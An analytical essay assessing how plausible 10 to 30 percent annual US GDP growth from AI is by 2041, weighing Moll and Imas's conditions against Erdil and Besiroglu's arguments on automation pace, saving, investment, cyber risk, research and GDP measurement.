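Past technologies spread slowly. In response to a prediction that US growth could exceed 20 percent within ten years, Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022) pointed to the second Industrial Revolution, which began around 1870. Fifty years later, people lived in an entirely different world, with electricity and a consumer society, but the blogger knew of no extreme growth figures for the years in between.

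Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, find that consumers and firms are rapidly adopting AI, though most firms use it lightly or not at all. They find little effect on aggregate productivity so far, and think productivity's recent pickup probably has older causes. Most of their analysis dates from June.

Workers' own reports suggest that AI is already replacing some human work. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarizes an August survey of 1,106 employed US adults, in which one in five said AI now does work they once gave to a coworker or contractor. That share doesn't measure how much work AI took over.

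The effect on jobs is clearest in software. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, cites Federal Reserve research that finds the United States has about 500,000 fewer coders than if earlier trends had continued. The number of coders kept growing, but much more slowly.

Even AI that does most of a job's tasks may not replace the worker. In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, the economist Luis Garicano considers AI that can do tasks that once needed a junior analyst or programmer. He thinks whether those jobs disappear depends on how hard it is to separate their tasks. If a manager can't separate writing a report from knowing whom to ask about it, the job still needs a person even when AI writes perfect reports.

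Moll and Imas likewise think adding AI to the economy differs from adding a million workers. A new worker can fill an existing vacancy, but a company may have to reorganize a job before AI can take over part of it. According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds*, Imas and co-authors argue elsewhere that the timing of AI's effects may depend on when it becomes competent at individual tasks and when it can coordinate work within firms. AI that could coordinate work would remove much of the need for people to reorganize jobs.

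Erdil and Besiroglu reply that slow automation is hard to reconcile with estimates of the computing power AI needs. The largest plausible gap they know of between AI that noticeably affects the economy and AI that can do everything is a ten-billionfold increase in training compute. They think closing that gap would take at most 30 to 40 years at current rates of progress. They add that if tasks are hard to substitute for one another, automating the last ones raises output far more than automating the first.

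That second point both helps and hurts the case for double-digit growth, because it puts the fastest growth at the end. The table uses the ceiling formula with an elasticity of 0.5 and assumes that machines take over 90 percent of tasks at a steady pace.

| Years to automate 90% of tasks | Growth first reaches 10% | Growth first reaches 30% | Size after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Year 1 | Year 10 | 100 |
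| 20 | Year 2 | Year 16 | 9.5 |
| 30 | Year 13 | Year 27 | 3.3 |
| 40 | Year 24 | Year 38 | 2.3 |

Like other results of the ceiling formula, these are upper limits on what automation contributes. With an elasticity of 0.3, growth in the 30-year case doesn't reach 10 percent until year 19. So Moll and Imas could be right about the next fifteen years even if automation, proceeding as slowly as Erdil and Besiroglu think plausible, eventually brings explosive growth.

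Regulation could also delay automation. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to work more like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, than like the regulation of nuclear power. AI could bring governments great wealth and military strength, and training it gets cheaper as algorithms improve, which makes restrictions harder to enforce. England tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers defeated the bans.

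However, those bans lasted into the 1840s, and Erdil and Besiroglu concede that AI regulation may cause delays. They doubt only that it could hold growth to its historical rate for several decades. Rules that kept AI from working unsupervised in hospitals, in courts and on building sites until 2040 would be enough to support Moll and Imas's claim.

### Spending on what machines make

Each product's weight in GDP growth depends on its share of spending. Suppose output from automated industries grows by 30 percent a year and everything else by 1 percent. If people spend half their money on automated products, GDP grows by about 15 percent. If they spend a tenth, it grows by about 4 percent. For GDP to grow by 10 percent, people would have to keep spending nearly a third of their money on automated products, even as those products became much cheaper.

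Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects spending to move toward the "relational sector," where the person who provides a service is part of what customers pay for. He compares this to the shift that moved 40 percent of American workers off farms. Moll and Imas extend the argument to anything people want that machines can't fully produce, including goods that need scarce physical inputs and services that rely on messy jobs.

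Restrepo calls work that growth doesn't require, such as live performance, "supplementary". Leaving it to people wouldn't limit factory output, but it could still slow measured growth. Erdil and Besiroglu suspect that people who expect a strong preference for human-made products aren't taking seriously the idea of AI that can flexibly replace human labor. Their reply doesn't address cases in which customers are paying specifically for a person to do the work.

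History gives a better reason to doubt that relational spending will soon make up most of the economy. Rich people have long bought more handmade goods than poor people, yet societies have become far richer and still spend almost nothing on human performers, because inventors kept giving people other things to buy. Over fifteen years, I expect health care and education to slow measured growth more, because people already spend a great deal on them and much of the work is hard to automate.

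So far, cheaper AI seems to attract more spending. Parekh reports that OpenAI's finance chief said usage of the GPT-5.6 Luna model rose tenfold after a price cut. If the cut was less than 90 percent, customers spent more on the model in total. But some may have switched from rival models, and more spending on AI may not mean more spending on the goods it helps produce.

Erdil and Besiroglu use a statistical rule of thumb to start assessing whether scarce physical inputs would limit growth. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the agricultural era and met one major new obstacle, when population stopped growing in step with output. From this record, the rule gives a 40 percent chance of another such obstacle before growth speeds up tenfold again. They lower that estimate considerably because they find enough land and energy for a much larger economy. For an acceleration from 3 to 10 percent,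 the rule gives about 26 percent before any adjustment.

### Buyers and investors

An economy that builds machines very quickly has to devote much of its output to them. In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues that this could leave AI innovators with too small a consumer market. If people consume a shrinking share of output, inventing new products for them may become unprofitable.

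Investment is also demand, so a building boom can sustain growth for years, but only while companies expect the extra capacity to pay off eventually.

Models give very different growth rates from automation depending on how much people save in response. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde's model gives either 11.7 or 2.2 percent a year, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%*. In the same model, households without savings suffer substantial losses.

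Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much saving explosive growth would take if AI could do all work but technology stopped improving. If people save a share s of output and machines hardly wear out, growth exceeds 30 percent when an AI worker costs less than

s^(10/7) × $150,000

One estimate is that enough computing to match a human brain would cost $15,000 per worker, which would require a saving rate of about 20 percent, close to what Americans save now. But if matching a brain takes ten times as much computing, people would have to save all of their output. The estimate also excludes the cost of robot bodies.

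The saving rate needed for fast growth depends heavily on how quickly machines wear out. If 30 percent of machines wear out each year, 30 percent growth requires a saving rate of about 40 percent, and 10 percent growth requires about 27 percent. An economy that had already automated everything would therefore need to save only moderately more than economies do today to grow by 10 percent a year.

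Double-digit growth requires investors to pay for the machines in advance. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* estimates the future growth implied by AI companies' spending. Its scenarios add between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030. Spread over four years, total growth would be roughly 3 to 13.5 percent a year. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes the faster scenarios as unlikely extremes, because they assume a 50 percent chance of a further productivity boom in each of two years. The paper's expected long-run growth rate is about 7 percent, which is well above Moll and Imas's baseline but still in single digits.

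Investors could lose patience before growth reaches double digits. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026), productivity may have to nearly triple for a trillion dollars of AI spending to pay off. If returns disappoint, companies will build less, and slower growth will make the remaining projects look less profitable.

Very fast investment has precedents. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, Besiroglu points out that many poorer countries have grown at double-digit rates while catching up with richer ones. Erdil and Besiroglu put China's best single years at around 15 percent. But those countries could copy proven technology and sell to richer customers abroad, which the United States could not do. China's experience makes 10 percent growth look physically feasible, but a 30 percent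 rate would be about twice that of its best years.

### Cyber incidents and unreliable AI

AI helps attackers as well as businesses, and Moll and Imas count the absence of destructive cyber incidents as a separate condition. Incidents would have to wipe out more than 4 percent of a year's output, or about $1.5 trillion in the United States, to cut growth from 15 percent to below 10 percent. A single disaster of that size would slow growth for one year and then raise it during the recovery, so only losses that kept rising would hold growth down for long.

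GDP also doesn't subtract destroyed wealth. If attackers ruined a company's servers, the lost production would lower GDP, but buying replacements could raise it. Attacks may have a larger effect on GDP if they make companies cautious enough to keep AI away from payments, power grids and customer records.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider a similar possibility, in which companies can't trust AI to do what they want and keep people in charge of important decisions. They think this could plausibly prevent explosive growth if people still did a quarter of tasks and the elasticity of substitution was about a third. Under the ceiling formula, output could then rise at most eightfold, which over fifteen years is still growth of 15 percent a year. Unreliable AI could therefore rule out sustained 30 percent growth but still allow 10 percent.

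### Automated research

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that a technology that automated all research and did nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. Added to today's 2 percent, that would bring growth close to Moll and Imas's baseline. According to the post, most of AI's value will come from doing ordinary work throughout the economy.

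Research would also speed up more in some fields than in others. In scenarios reported by EconoTimes, where AI takes on all nonphysical scientific work, output rises 15-fold in computer science and statistics but only doubles in some other fields. Even in software, more researchers may not bring proportionally more progress. Trammell argues in a July report, summarized by Epoch AI, that millions of virtual researchers could be limited by how well they can divide up their work and recombine the results.

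Fast growth may not require a research explosion, though. Erdil and Besiroglu's saving calculation assumes that technology never improves, and growth still exceeds 30 percent if AI workers are cheap enough. This is the main reason they think the difficulty of research is very unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu take one objection to that calculation seriously. In the past, doubling the number of workers mostly meant that twice as many people consumed the same things. AI workers don't consume, so the existing population would have to consume far more, and without new inventions it might run out of things worth buying. They answer that in most countries, giving everyone the living standard of the richest residents would multiply GDP many times over without any new technology. For that growth to happen, the income would have to reach people who would spend it.

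### What GDP would miss

An AI boom might be larger than the official figures show. GDP counts what people buy at market prices, so it misses most of the value of free services. But Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that including free content would have raised US growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year from 1995 to 2014.

Falling prices are a bigger measurement problem. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. A company that spends the same amount each year therefore gets far more from AI, but GDP won't reflect this unless statisticians adjust for quality.

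Korinek and Patrick McKelvey tried to make that adjustment in a May paper. They put US spending on AI computing at about $250 billion a year (Conversable Economist, *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI*, 2026). They estimate that the AI sector's real output grew by about 2,600 percent a year, mostly because of better algorithms (Marginal Revolution, *AI in gdp*, 2026).

To see how much this could matter, take the sector's share of GDP, about 0.8 percent, and multiply it by the logarithm of its 27-fold growth:

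0.008 × ln 27 ≈ 0.026

This would add about 2.6 percentage points to annual growth, more than doubling the US rate. That estimate is almost certainly too high. Businesses use a lot of AI computing to make other products, and GDP already includes those products. Also, 27 times as much AI output, measured this way, is not worth 27 times as much to the people using it.

Nvidia designs AI chips in the United States but has them made abroad, and Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) finds that official GDP figures miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the country. US companies now invest about $400 billion a year in computing equipment, much of it imported, and statisticians subtract those imports from GDP. Epoch AI estimates that the omission of Nvidia's income understates US growth by about 0.3 percentage points and says the gap could reach 2 points by 2028, in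 which case growth of 11 percent could appear as 9 percent.

Goldman Sachs found a smaller gap, estimating that AI infrastructure had added $160 billion to "true" US GDP since late 2022, most of it missing from official figures (Fortune, 2025). The $160 billion is about half a percent of GDP, or less than 0.2 points of growth a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu think measurement errors are unlikely to hide explosive growth, partly because competent agencies would correct any large and predictable error. The Nvidia gap suggests that corrections can take years. Even so, a gap of 2 percentage points could not make 30 percent growth look like 4 percent, and it matters mainly when growth is close to a threshold.

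### Ten percent or thirty percent

Moll and Imas say all five conditions must hold for double-digit growth. That is too strict for 10 percent growth, because in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15 percent even though people still do all physical work and faster research adds almost nothing. The scenario does require rapid adoption and enormous investment. Spending must also stay partly on automated products, but a burst of growth lasting a few years could end before spending shifted very far.

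Growth of 30 percent or more requires much more. Machines would have to do most physical work, and people would have to save far more than Americans do now while still buying what machines make. Technological progress would also have to be explosive, unless machines were already cheap enough for their number to grow that fast without it. Large cyber losses could prevent growth at either rate, but it would take much larger losses to bring 30 percent growth down to single digits.

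The number of conditions is also a poor guide to the probability that all of them hold. Five independent conditions, each with a 70 percent chance of holding, would have a 17 percent chance of all holding. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against multiplying probabilities this way because many objections to rapid growth depend on the same uncertain number, the elasticity of substitution across tasks. AI good enough to run whole departments would also attract investment and speed up research, so several conditions could hold or fail together.

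"Extremely unlikely" fairly describes 30 percent growth by 2041, and probably also 10 percent growth sustained for most of that time. It seems too strong for a single year above 10 percent, especially since Moll and Imas call the uncertainty around their numbers enormous. A few years of very rapid office automation and data center construction could produce such a year, even if growth then fell back to 4 percent.
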